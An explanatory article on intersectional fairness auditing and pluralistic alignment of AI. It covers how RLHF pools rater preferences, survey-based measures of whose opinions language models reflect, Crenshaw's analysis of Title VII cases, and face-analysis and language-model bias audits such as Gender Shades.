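# Intersectional Fairness Auditing and Pluralistic AI Value Alignment

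## What does it mean to ask whose values a language model reflects?

Intersectional fairness auditing means testing a finished AI system separately on people who belong to several social groups at once, such as Black women, as well as on each group on its own. The idea goes back to 1989, when the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that discrimination law overlooked Black women by considering race and sex one at a time. Pluralistic alignment, a younger field, aims to make AI systems serve people with different values without averaging those values together.

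The two fields meet in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask these programs questions that have no agreed answer, such as questions about abortion, gun laws or how much the government should spend on schools. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) counts any reply to such a question, including a refusal, as expressing an opinion. These opinions come from the people who wrote the training text, judged the model's answers and designed the system, and the paper does not assume that the model holds any of its own. It therefore makes sense to ask whose opinions the answers resemble.

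### How human judgements get into a model

A language model starts out as a text predictor. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web, until it predicts well what comes next. At that stage it continues text more than it answers questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a model that completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then continues with unrelated text about gambling legislation and calendar entries. Further training turns the predictor into an assistant. Part of that training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on people's judgements about which of several answers is better.

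OpenAI's researchers described the standard method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. For each of about 33,000 other prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine machine-written answers from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings to train a second program to predict them. This program, the reward model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the language model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an optimisation algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

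The reward model's numbers come from a simple formula. If answer *a* has score *r(a)* and answer *b* has score *r(b)*, the formula puts the probability that a person prefers *a* at

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. The score depends on the prompt and the answer, but not on who was judging.

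In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, about 40 contractors judged the model's outputs, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to save money the researchers usually had only one person label each comparison. The paper acknowledges these limits in a section on whom the method aligns a model to. The contractors were not the only influence: the researchers wrote the labelling instructions, OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and the customer waiting list had begun with OpenAI employees and their networks.

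RLHF is now one stage in a longer process, and AI systems supply much of the feedback that people once gave. According to Lambert, whose book was last revised in September 2026, the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive asset, and outsiders do not know how they combine human and AI feedback. He says it is still an open question who the raters are, how many people it takes to represent a population, and whether disagreement between raters is noise or information.

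### Why pooling judgements can favour some people's values

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They imagine a company that builds an assistant for college applicants and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most of the customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the trained assistant mentions it less. This is slightly better for most users, but poorer students lose information they needed to see how they could afford college.

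Suppose 80% of the customers are well off and prefer an answer without the grant by 1 unit of benefit, while the other 20% would gain 10 units from an answer that includes it. Including the grant produces an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per customer, so it is the better policy by that measure. But a comparison records only which answer a person picked, so the answer without the grant gets the higher score because four in five people picked it.

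Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this. With unlimited data and every pair of answers equally likely to come up, standard preference training ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the alternatives. How strongly people feel affects the ranking only when it changes which answer they choose. With more than two options, the majority's favourite can rank below an answer that more people find tolerable. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists two opposite failures, one in which a large group's strong preference is diluted and one in which a small group's rare but important preference disappears.

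The majority among raters is also not the majority in a country. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that training one reward model on pooled labels from an unrepresentative set of contractors optimises some rule for combining preferences, but not society's preferences. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, accept that pooling can help where a system must eventually take one action. It becomes a problem when one broadly acceptable answer replaces the range of people's views. Researchers have proposed alternatives, but *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that none had yet reached a widely available model.

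### Single-attribute groups and intersectional subgroups

An auditor who asks whose values a model reflects has to divide people into groups. A single-attribute group is everyone who shares one attribute, such as all women or all Black respondents. An intersectional subgroup is everyone who shares a combination of attributes, such as Black women over 50.

Each new attribute adds to the number of groups but multiplies the number of subgroups. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of how people judge the safety of AI-generated images, divided its raters into two genders, five ethnicities and three age bands. That makes 10 single-attribute groups but 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 subgroups. The study recruited 23 to 25 people for each subgroup, which gave it around 140 raters of each ethnicity. Adding education in four levels and religion in six would make 20 single-attribute groups and 720 subgroups. A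 survey of 1,000 people would then have fewer than two per subgroup on average.

When an auditor divides survey respondents into finer groups, the estimates for each group become less certain. Ordinary surveys make this worse because they do not recruit evenly. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) notes that one round of a major US survey panel contains roughly thirty Black Republicans.

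### Treatment of a group and reflection of its values

People who call a model biased may mean either of two things. They may mean that it treats some people worse, by making more mistakes for them, insulting them or assuming the worst of them. Or they may mean that its answers to contested questions reflect some people's views more than others'. A chatbot could help everyone equally well and politely while always taking the same side on gun control, and another could closely reproduce a group's survey answers but still write demeaning stories about its members.

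In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) tested how seven reward models treat demographic groups and whose opinions they reflect. One of the treatment tests describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. The right answer is that the description doesn't give enough information to tell, and a reward model that scores "The Muslim" highest has learned a stereotype. To test reflection, Yang used opinion-poll questions, which have no right answer. The reward models scored every option, and Yang converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

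The reward models differed in the stereotypes they favoured but were much more alike in whose opinions they favoured, a pattern that a stereotype test alone would have missed. When groups were ranked from best to worst matched, the average correlation between models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. People from the American South with less formal education were matched best.

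A gap in how a model treats different groups is usually a fault, but a gap in how well it reflects their views needs further argument to count as one. No single set of answers can match both Democrats and Republicans on guns, and, as Santurkar and colleagues point out, closely matching racist views would be undesirable. They offer their measurements as a way to find problems and warn developers against simply maximising the score.

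### Comparing a model's answers with a group's

Researchers usually measure whose values a model reflects by giving it an opinion poll. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, the data set that most later work uses, from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US survey organisation. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions and the answers of 60 demographic groups. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reproduces a question about how high a priority the federal government should give to spending more on education. Of the people polled, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% called it a lower priority, and 3.9% were against it.

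An auditor asks the model the same question and records the probability it assigns to each answer letter. After excluding refusals and rescaling the remaining probabilities to total 100%, the auditor can compare them with the percentages for the whole population or any group. The auditor can ask the question without giving information about any person, which produces the model's default answer, or use persona prompting, which asks the model to answer as, for example, a Democrat would.

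Comparing two sets of percentages calls for a measure of distance. Total variation distance is the easiest to interpret. Take an invented question:

| Answer | Group | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 50% | 40% | 10 |
| Unsure | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Disagree | 20% | 30% | 10 |

The differences add up to 20, and the distance is half of that, or 10 points. The formula is TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, summed over the answers *y*. A distance of 10 points means that 10 in every 100 members of the group would have to change their answer for the two columns to match. The sum is halved because it counts each of them twice, once at the answer they leave and once at the answer they join. Rennard and Xypolopoulos work through a Pew question on worry about paying bills. The population split 34/40/26 between "a lot", "a little" and "not at all", and people earning $100,000 or more split 12/43/45,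 which gives a distance of 22 points.

Total variation ignores the order of the answers. If everyone in a group says "a great deal", a model that always picks "a fair amount" and one that always picks "not at all" are both 100 points away. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps along the scale the answers have to move. On a four-point scale, "a fair amount" then scores 0.67 on their index of agreement and "not at all" scores 0.

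The study tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long since superseded. The views of all 60 demographic groups were closer to those of the US population as a whole than any model's were. OpenAI's feedback-trained models leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. All the models poorly matched the views of people over 65 and widowed people. One OpenAI model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, even though real groups are divided. Prompting the models to adopt a group's persona improved the match slightly, but the gaps between groups remained.

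Those figures are dated, but researchers still use the method. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) applied it to GPT-4.1 and found agreement of 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans, a small lean toward Democrats. *Necessary for What?* (2026) used Pew data to audit how models use a respondent's demographic details, and included models as recent as GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5. The near-unanimity also persists. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), GPT-6-sol played a pool of varied US personas, and on three of five Pew questions 97 to 100% of them gave the same answer. The same study tested whether six models could reproduce which of two groups favoured an option more, and the best model was right in 51 of 110 comparisons. Jo moved from measurement to training, and reduced a small model's average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on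 questions it had not seen. All of this work relies on multiple-choice answers, which may not carry over to open conversation, and survey measures have other limits too.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Closely matching a population is only one thing a person might want from a model when people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers; it is named after the "Overton window", a political term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user selects. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population does.

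Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference with a city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. An Overton reply would cover expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and leaving access as it is. A steerable model told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility would argue consistently from that position. If residents were split 50/30/20 over the three options, a distributional model would give the three answers in those proportions.

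Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless decision gives fringe claims the same weight as sound ones. Steerable pluralism can reduce people to a stereotype if the model is steered by a broad label. Sorensen and colleagues cite Crenshaw on this point and suggest that evaluators may need to consider attributes in combination. Distributional pluralism means repeating a population's harmful opinions at the rate the population holds them, and it is unclear which population a chatbot with users everywhere should match.

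Whichever kind a developer chooses, they must also decide whose answers to compare the model's with, and an average can hide large errors. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical cases, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. In one group 80% say yes, and in the other 20% do. A model answering as each group in turn reverses these figures. Its overall result is 50% yes, matching the people's, so the distance is zero for the whole population but 60 points for each group.

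Breaking the results down by group exposes that error. But results for "women" or "Black respondents" are also averages over people who differ in age, religion, income and much else, so an audit that checks one attribute at a time can still miss errors that cancel out within each group. Rennard and Xypolopoulos observe that audits comparing models with real survey answers have mostly scored one attribute at a time. Scoring combinations of attributes is harder because there are many subgroups and few people in each.

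## What did Crenshaw find wrong with judging discrimination one attribute at a time?

Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, used three lawsuits to examine how American courts handled Black women's claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Crenshaw argued that judges treated race and sex as separate questions and took white women as the standard case of sex discrimination and Black men as the standard case of race discrimination, so the courts protected Black women only where their experience matched that of white women or Black men.

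### General Motors and the claim that fell between two categories

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled on a suit by five Black women. According to Crenshaw, General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job when the company laid off workers by seniority in a later recession. The women argued that the seniority system continued the effects of the company's past discrimination.

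The judge would not hear a claim specifically for Black women. The plaintiffs could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both", because he thought combining them would create a "super-remedy" that Congress never intended. General Motors had hired women before 1964, all of them white, so he saw no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate. He also dismissed the race claim and recommended that the women join another race discrimination suit against the company. They replied that theirs was not purely a race claim. The plaintiffs in the other suit later won in part, but Crenshaw notes that the court there never considered the seniority system.

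An invented employer with 700 applicants shows what this reasoning can miss:

| Applicants | Applied | Hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 420 | 80 | 19% |
| White women | 180 | 40 | 22% |
| Black men | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Black women | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| All men | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| All women | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| All white applicants | 600 | 120 | 20% |
| All Black applicants | 100 | 20 | 20% |

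The employer rejected all 20 Black women who applied, which would happen only about once in 87 tries if each had a 20% chance of being hired. Anyone who checks only the bottom four rows will miss this, because the employer hired women at the same rate as men, and Black applicants at the same rate as white ones. The Missouri judge's test was looser than comparing these rates, since it was enough for him that General Motors had hired some women.

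But a combined claim might still have failed. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the Title VII claims in 1977 for a different reason. The Supreme Court had just decided that the Act protects ordinary seniority systems, even those that carry forward discrimination from before the Act.

### The worry about unlimited classes

The judge also feared that allowing a combined claim would create new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination," which he said would open Pandora's box. Each added attribute does multiply the number of combinations.

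In a footnote, Crenshaw applied the General Motors rule to white men. Suppose a white man complains that his employer favours women and minorities over him. Under the rule, he would have to prove race discrimination and sex discrimination separately. He could not prove the first, because the employer does not disadvantage white women, or the second, because it does not disadvantage Black men. His claim combines race and sex just as the Black women's did, yet Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected a white man's claim on that ground. She argued that judges took white men as the norm and so did not notice that "white man" combines two attributes.

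The footnote shows that courts had been hearing one kind of combined claim without trouble, although it doesn't establish how many kinds they should accept. The number matters less in a lawsuit than the judge supposed, because a court has to consider only the combination that the plaintiff brings, whereas an auditor who sets out to check every combination can't limit the number this way.

### Hughes Helicopters and the numbers that ran out

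Tommie Moore worked for Hughes Helicopters in Culver City, California. She alleged that the company passed over Black women for supervisors' jobs and for the top grades of craft work. The Ninth Circuit's *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, Inc* (1983), an appeals court ruling, sets out the figures she relied on. These are the ones for June 1979:

| | Top craft grades | First-level supervisors |
|---|---|---|
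| White men | 339 | 64 |
| White women | 6 | 3 |
| Black men | 35 | 10 |
| Black women | 0 | 2 |
| All employees, including other groups | 435 | 91 |

Over the period in dispute, Black women made up an average of 4.9% of the workers in Moore's bargaining unit.

Moore wanted to represent all the women or all the Black workers in the unit, but the trial court let her represent only Black women. In her earlier complaint to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles discrimination complaints, she had alleged discrimination against her as a Black woman and never simply as a woman. The court therefore doubted that she could represent white women, and the Ninth Circuit agreed.

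Crenshaw objected that a white woman who alleges discrimination "against females" also speaks from the position of one race. Her claim looks more general than Moore's because nobody asks her to mention her race, but she may be no better able to represent all women. Crenshaw's article leaves out another reason the Ninth Circuit gave for not letting Moore represent Black men. Moore's testimony suggested that she didn't believe Hughes discriminated against them when it chose supervisors.

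The narrower class weakened Moore's evidence. She was arguing disparate impact, which meant using statistics to show that an employer's practice falls harder on a protected group, and she could no longer cite the small number of women of all races in the better jobs. At the expected share of 4.9%, Black women would have held four or five of Hughes's 91 supervisor jobs, and they held two. Crenshaw reports that the court would not find discrimination on so small a difference, because promoting just two more Black women would have produced the expected share.

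The strength of the evidence from the craft jobs depended almost entirely on the comparison group. Hughes had no Black women among its 435 craft workers. At a rate of 4.9%, one would expect about 21, and chance alone would produce zero less than once in a billion times. But the court wanted to count only Black women qualified for the work, and it supported its finding with figures showing that Black women held 0.2% of comparable jobs in the Los Angeles area. At that rate, one would expect 0.9, and chance alone would produce zero about 42% of the time. The 0.2% may itself have reflected discrimination by other employers.

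### Travenol and the men left out of the remedy

*Payne v. Travenol* also raised a question of representation, in this case whether Black women could represent Black men. Willie Mae Payne sued over race discrimination at a pharmaceutical plant in Cleveland, Mississippi, along with another Black woman and a Black man. According to the Fifth Circuit's opinion in *Payne v. Travenol Laboratories, Inc* (1982), the plant employed no Black workers until a Navy affirmative action office pressed it to in the mid-1960s. Until 1968 it also asked the state employment service to send only men for the job of material handler and only women for the lower-paid job of assembler. Payne later added a charge of sex discrimination. The male plaintiff withdrew because of his religious views, and in 1974 the trial judge removed Black men from the class.

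The judge ruled this way because no man remained among the named plaintiffs and the women now claimed that the company favoured men at their expense. The Fifth Circuit upheld the decision but warned other judges not to presume that such claims create a conflict between women and men. A Black woman who says that her employer prefers white men to everyone else could represent both women and Black workers.

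At Travenol, the conflict over the material handlers' jobs was real, because any job a woman gained there was one a man did not get. But the men and women had the same complaint about race. The plaintiffs had asked the judge to notify Black men so that one could step forward, which would have allowed the judge to divide the class in two, but the judge declined. He went on to find extensive race discrimination at the plant, and the women could prove it with figures for all Black workers, which Moore could not have done. The remedy still went only to the women. Goldberg, dissenting in *Payne v. Travenol Laboratories, Inc.*, objected that the majority was denying relief to Black men whom the trial court had found to be victims of discrimination.

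Crenshaw argued that the case showed how the courts had forced Black women either to describe all the discrimination they faced and lose the right to represent Black men, or to leave out the discrimination based on sex.

### The most advantaged members as the standard case

Crenshaw admits that her complaints may look inconsistent. She objects that the judge in the General Motors case treated Black women as no different from white women, but also that judges in the other two cases treated them as too different to represent anyone else. She answers that Black women can suffer discrimination in several ways. She compares them to someone injured at a crossroads, where the traffic that caused the accident may have come from one direction or from several at once.

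A Black woman may face the same discrimination as white women or Black men. She may face both kinds at once, which Crenshaw calls double discrimination. She may also face discrimination aimed at Black women in particular, which is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination".

The last two differ numerically. Suppose an employer hires 20% of all applicants, 15% of women and 15% of Black applicants. If it hires 10% of Black women, their 10-point shortfall equals the sum of the two 5-point shortfalls, so their disadvantage is additive. In the invented table of 700 applicants, women and Black applicants have no shortfall, so the sum predicts a 20% hiring rate for Black women. The employer hires none, and the whole 20-point gap is an interaction, meaning the part that the sum does not explain. Crenshaw counted both as harms, so a test that looks only for interactions would miss the additive harm.

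Crenshaw traced the courts' trouble to the assumption that a discriminator treats everyone in a category alike. A judge who believes this can read a case in which Black women fare worse than white women in two ways. Either the employer is not discriminating against women, as in the General Motors ruling, or the two groups have conflicting interests and cannot sue together, as in *Moore*. Courts also asked whether the plaintiff would have been treated fairly "but for" her race or "but for" her sex, a test that suits people with one disadvantage. Crenshaw pictures a basement where people stand on one another's shoulders, with those with the most disadvantages at the bottom. People on the floor above open a hatch for anyone who can say that only the ceiling holds them back, and in practice only those at the top of the stack can climb through.

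Crenshaw did not think an extra legal category for Black women would be enough. She wrote that exclusion could not be solved "simply by including Black women within an already established analytical structure", and she wanted reform to begin with the most disadvantaged people. Critics now accuse machine-learning researchers of keeping the categories but dropping her approach to reform.

The rest of the article turns from courts to political movements, a subject closer to opinions and values. Crenshaw asks how feminists can claim that "women believe" or "women need" something when the claim does not fit Black women. She quotes a writer who said that society teaches people to see women as dependent and passive, and replies that people do not see Black women as passive. She also describes a meeting of female law professors who each listed the three main things that described them. Almost all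 the white women put their gender first or second and none listed race, while every woman of colour put race first and gender next. Bridges notes in *Intersectionality* that Crenshaw developed the idea further two years later, in *Mapping the Margins* (1991), an article about violence against women of colour.

### What happened to combined claims

Some courts had accepted combined claims before Crenshaw wrote. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), the Fifth Circuit held that an employer can discriminate against Black women without discriminating against Black men or white women. It read the "or" in Title VII's list of attributes as meaning any or all of them. Crenshaw mentions the case but says even courts that accepted combined claims treated Black women's claims as departures from the standard claim. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a court agreed to consider two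 attributes together but not three, for fear of turning Title VII into a "many-headed Hydra". In *Lam v. University of Hawai'i* (1994), the Ninth Circuit criticised a lower court for supposing it could assess racism and sexism separately.

These rulings do not show how most plaintiffs fared. In *Multiple Disadvantages* (2011), Best, Edelman and colleagues studied a random sample of 1,014 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They counted a claim as intersectional if the plaintiff alleged discrimination on more than one of four grounds: race, sex, age and national origin. Plaintiffs won outright in 15% of cases with intersectional claims and about 30% of the others. After adjusting for differences such as the type of court and the number of actions the plaintiff had challenged, the researchers predicted win rates of 13% for intersectional claims and 28% for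 single-ground claims.

Intersectional claims may fail more often partly because people with weak cases allege everything they can think of, which one federal judge compared to throwing spaghetti at a wall to see what sticks. If that were the whole explanation, adding a charge such as retaliation to a race claim should lower a plaintiff's chances of winning by a similar amount, but Best and colleagues found that it lowered them much less. They concede that they cannot determine from written opinions how strong the cases were. Their definition of an intersectional case is also broader than Crenshaw's. Only 60 of the 178 intersectional cases paired race with sex alone, and a white man who alleged race and sex discrimination would have counted.

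One finding does resemble the General Motors ruling. Intersectional claims had a predicted success rate of 10% when plaintiffs sued under both Title VII and Section 1981, and 19% when they did not. Section 1981, a law from after the Civil War, covers race but not sex. The figures fit an earlier legal scholar's argument that judges who rejected the race claim under Section 1981 then removed race from the Title VII claim too, leaving only sex.

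The study also compared the plaintiffs themselves. When the researchers considered race and sex separately, they saw no important difference between men and women. When they combined the two, the results were 38% for white women, 31% for white men, 15% for nonwhite men and 11% for nonwhite women. Women did better than men among white plaintiffs but slightly worse among nonwhite plaintiffs, which the overall comparison of men and women had hidden. However, the opinions identified only 20 white women and 36 white men, most did not mention race, and the gap between nonwhite men and women was not statistically significant.

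Accounts disagree about how courts have treated combined claims since then. *Mo' Claims Mo' Problems* (2012) cites research showing that courts let plaintiffs combine attributes but that most still analysed each one separately. The law firm Outten & Golden wrote in *Inequality Squared* (2022) that judges were increasingly recognising combined discrimination. *Lam's Legacy*, a more recent article in the *California Law Review*, calls the 1994 ruling the "high water mark" and concludes that courts have struggled with such claims in the thirty years since.

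California wrote the principle into its statutes with Senate Bill 1137, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 27 September 2024 and which took effect on 1 January 2025. The act amended three sets of state law, covering businesses, public education, and employment and housing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1137* (2024) describes it as clarifying that those laws already forbid discrimination based on a combination of protected traits. Reed Smith's *California adopts intersectionality into anti-discrimination laws* reports that the bill's sponsor wanted California to be the first state to recognise intersectionality explicitly. The National Law Review points out that EEOC guidance on Title VII already offered similar protection. New York City's narrower rule for hiring software requires auditors to report results for combinations of race and sex.

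California's act addresses the problem in *DeGraffenreid*, where the judge refused to hear the combined claim. Small numbers would still be a problem for a plaintiff in Moore's position who relied on statistics, because only two of the 91 supervisors were Black women.

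## What have intersectional audits of AI systems found?

An auditor who chooses the test data can include enough people from every subgroup to avoid the small numbers that weakened Tommie Moore's case. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) did this for commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It was the first evaluation of such programs to report accuracy for combinations of gender and skin type.

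### A test set of 1,270 parliamentarians

Researchers usually test face-analysis programs on a benchmark, a fixed collection of labelled photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two benchmarks and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A (4.4%) were darker-skinned women, so a program could get all 22 wrong and still score above 95%.

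They therefore built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliamentarians are public figures, and government websites offer their photographs under permissive licences. These countries ranked high for women's share of seats, and pairing African with Nordic countries gave a wide range of skin tones. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark, about 270 people, and the other three subgroups made up 23% to 30% each.

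Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type instead of race for two main reasons. People in one racial category can look very different, so a benchmark full of lighter-skinned Black faces would reveal little about how a program handles darker-skinned ones. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. Another advantage of skin type is that it affects the photograph itself, since default camera settings suit lighter skin.

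Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin cancer. They and a third annotator labelled every face, and a board-certified dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They grouped types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker, partly because a label judged from a photograph can easily be one step off. The scale is coarse for this purpose, since three of its six steps can apply to people perceived as white. The annotators judged gender from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. They used only "male" and "female" because the programs gave only those two answers, and they acknowledged that this leaves out transgender people.

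### What the three programs got wrong

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a company based in China. The table shows the percentage of faces that each program assigned to the wrong gender.

| Faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Lighter-skinned people | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
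| Darker-skinned people | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |

A company that published only the top row could advertise an accuracy of 88% to 94%. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people in the benchmark but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors.

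An auditor who looked only at gender or only at skin type would still have found a large gap in this table, whereas no single-attribute row revealed the treatment of Black women by the invented employer with 700 applicants. Most of the disadvantage for darker-skinned women was additive. Microsoft's error rate was 4.4 points above its overall rate for women and 6.6 points above it for darker-skinned people. Adding both to the overall rate predicts 17.3% for darker-skinned women. The actual rate was 20.8%, so the interaction was 3.5 points. The same calculation gives an interaction of 4.1 points for IBM and 6.7 for Face++.

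The subgroup rows were still needed to show which people the programs misclassified most often. Face++ got only 0.7% of darker-skinned men wrong, even though its error rate for darker-skinned people overall was 16.5%. Microsoft's 10.7% error rate for women is an average of 1.7% for lighter-skinned women and 20.8% for darker-skinned women, so collecting more photographs of lighter-skinned women would have done almost nothing to lower it.

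Differences in photo quality could have produced the same pattern, because the portraits from the European parliaments tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at South Africa's parliament, whose portraits included both lighter and darker skin and matched the European ones in resolution. Among its 437 members, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and no one else. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of darker-skinned women and IBM 33.1%, while neither had an error rate above 5.7% for any other subgroup.

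This makes image quality an unlikely explanation for most of the gap, although the South African set included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. It does not prove that skin tone itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that people with darker skin may more often have face shapes, or ways of presenting as a woman or a man, that were rare in the training photographs. The companies had not disclosed which photographs they used.

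### The second test

Microsoft, IBM and Face++ received the audit results in December 2017, two months before publication, and all three released new versions within seven months of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same test on the new versions in August 2018. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best- and worst-classified subgroups had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall accuracy had also risen at all three companies.

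Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. The contrast with the first three companies suggests that being publicly named pushed them to act. It doesn't prove this, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and either might have improved since. The first three could also have tuned their programs to this set of faces, since *Gender Shades* explained how to rebuild it.

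A measured error rate can depend heavily on which guesses the auditor counts. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM counted only the guesses that its program made with more than 99% confidence. In the 2017 audit, the program's confidence was close to 100% for lighter-skinned people but ranged down to about 75% for darker-skinned women, so a strict cut-off would tend to exclude the hardest faces from the subgroup with the most errors.

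Improvement at guessing gender also does not necessarily carry over to other tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms in 2019 and regularly found the highest rates of false matches among African American women.

### Changing two words at once

Auditors of language models can vary identity by changing only the words in a text that indicate it. *HInter* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) automates this. The tool finds words that indicate race, gender or body type in an existing text and swaps them for others from a dictionary that the researchers extracted from annotated social media posts. It makes three versions, changing the first word, the second, or both. A grammar check then discards versions whose sentence structure has changed, which removed about 98% of them. The model classifies the original and the remaining versions,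 and the tool counts any change in the answer as bias.

In one test, GPT-3.5 had to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. The review mentioned "people" who make the world laugh and "British" moviegoers, and the model called it negative. Replacing "people" with "trans women" or "British" with "Pakistani" alone did not change the answer, but making both replacements changed it to positive. Souani and colleagues describe such a bias as hidden because neither change alone reveals it. It is a small example of what fairness theorists call gerrymandering, where a system passes every single-attribute check but fails on a combination of attributes.

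Across 18 models, 14.6% of the versions with two changes altered the model's answer. In 16.6% of those cases the bias was hidden, meaning that tests of single changes would have given no warning of it. They would have given some warning in the rest. Hidden bias was therefore uncommon, appearing in about 2.4% of all two-change tests.

The first figure is hard to interpret because every changed answer counts as bias. When GPT-3.5 sorted European Union laws under 100 subject labels, two changes to the text altered its answer 91% of the time, compared with 7% for film reviews. A model choosing from 100 labels may change its answer after almost any edit, and a changed label doesn't necessarily disadvantage anyone. Swapping neutral words in the same texts would show how much of the 91% is ordinary instability. The models tested are also old, mainly GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and relatives of BERT, so the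 figures are better evidence that hidden bias can occur than of how common it is now.

### Gaps in confidence

A model can give the same answer for different subgroups but be less confident in it for some. Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models* using coreference, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. In one test sentence, a physician sees a nurse and calls "her" to do CPR. The model has to complete a statement about whom "her" refers to, and the grammar makes "nurse" the right answer.

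The confidence score is the probability the model gives to the right occupation minus the probability it gives to the wrong one. If "nurse" is right, a model that gives 0.7 to "nurse" and 0.2 to "physician" scores 0.5. The researchers placed one of 25 descriptions, such as "young", "Muslim" or "transgender", before one or both occupations. Combined with male and female pronouns, these descriptions made 50 subgroups and 245,700 test sentences. For each attribute, such as age or religion, the researchers reported the gap between the subgroups with the highest and lowest average confidence.

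Across the five models tested, confidence gaps reached 40% and exceeded 20% for seven of the ten attributes. Confidence was lowest for people with two disadvantages in jobs that run against a stereotype, such as transgender women in occupations that men have historically dominated. A hiring tool that declined to answer when its confidence was low would leave these people out more often.

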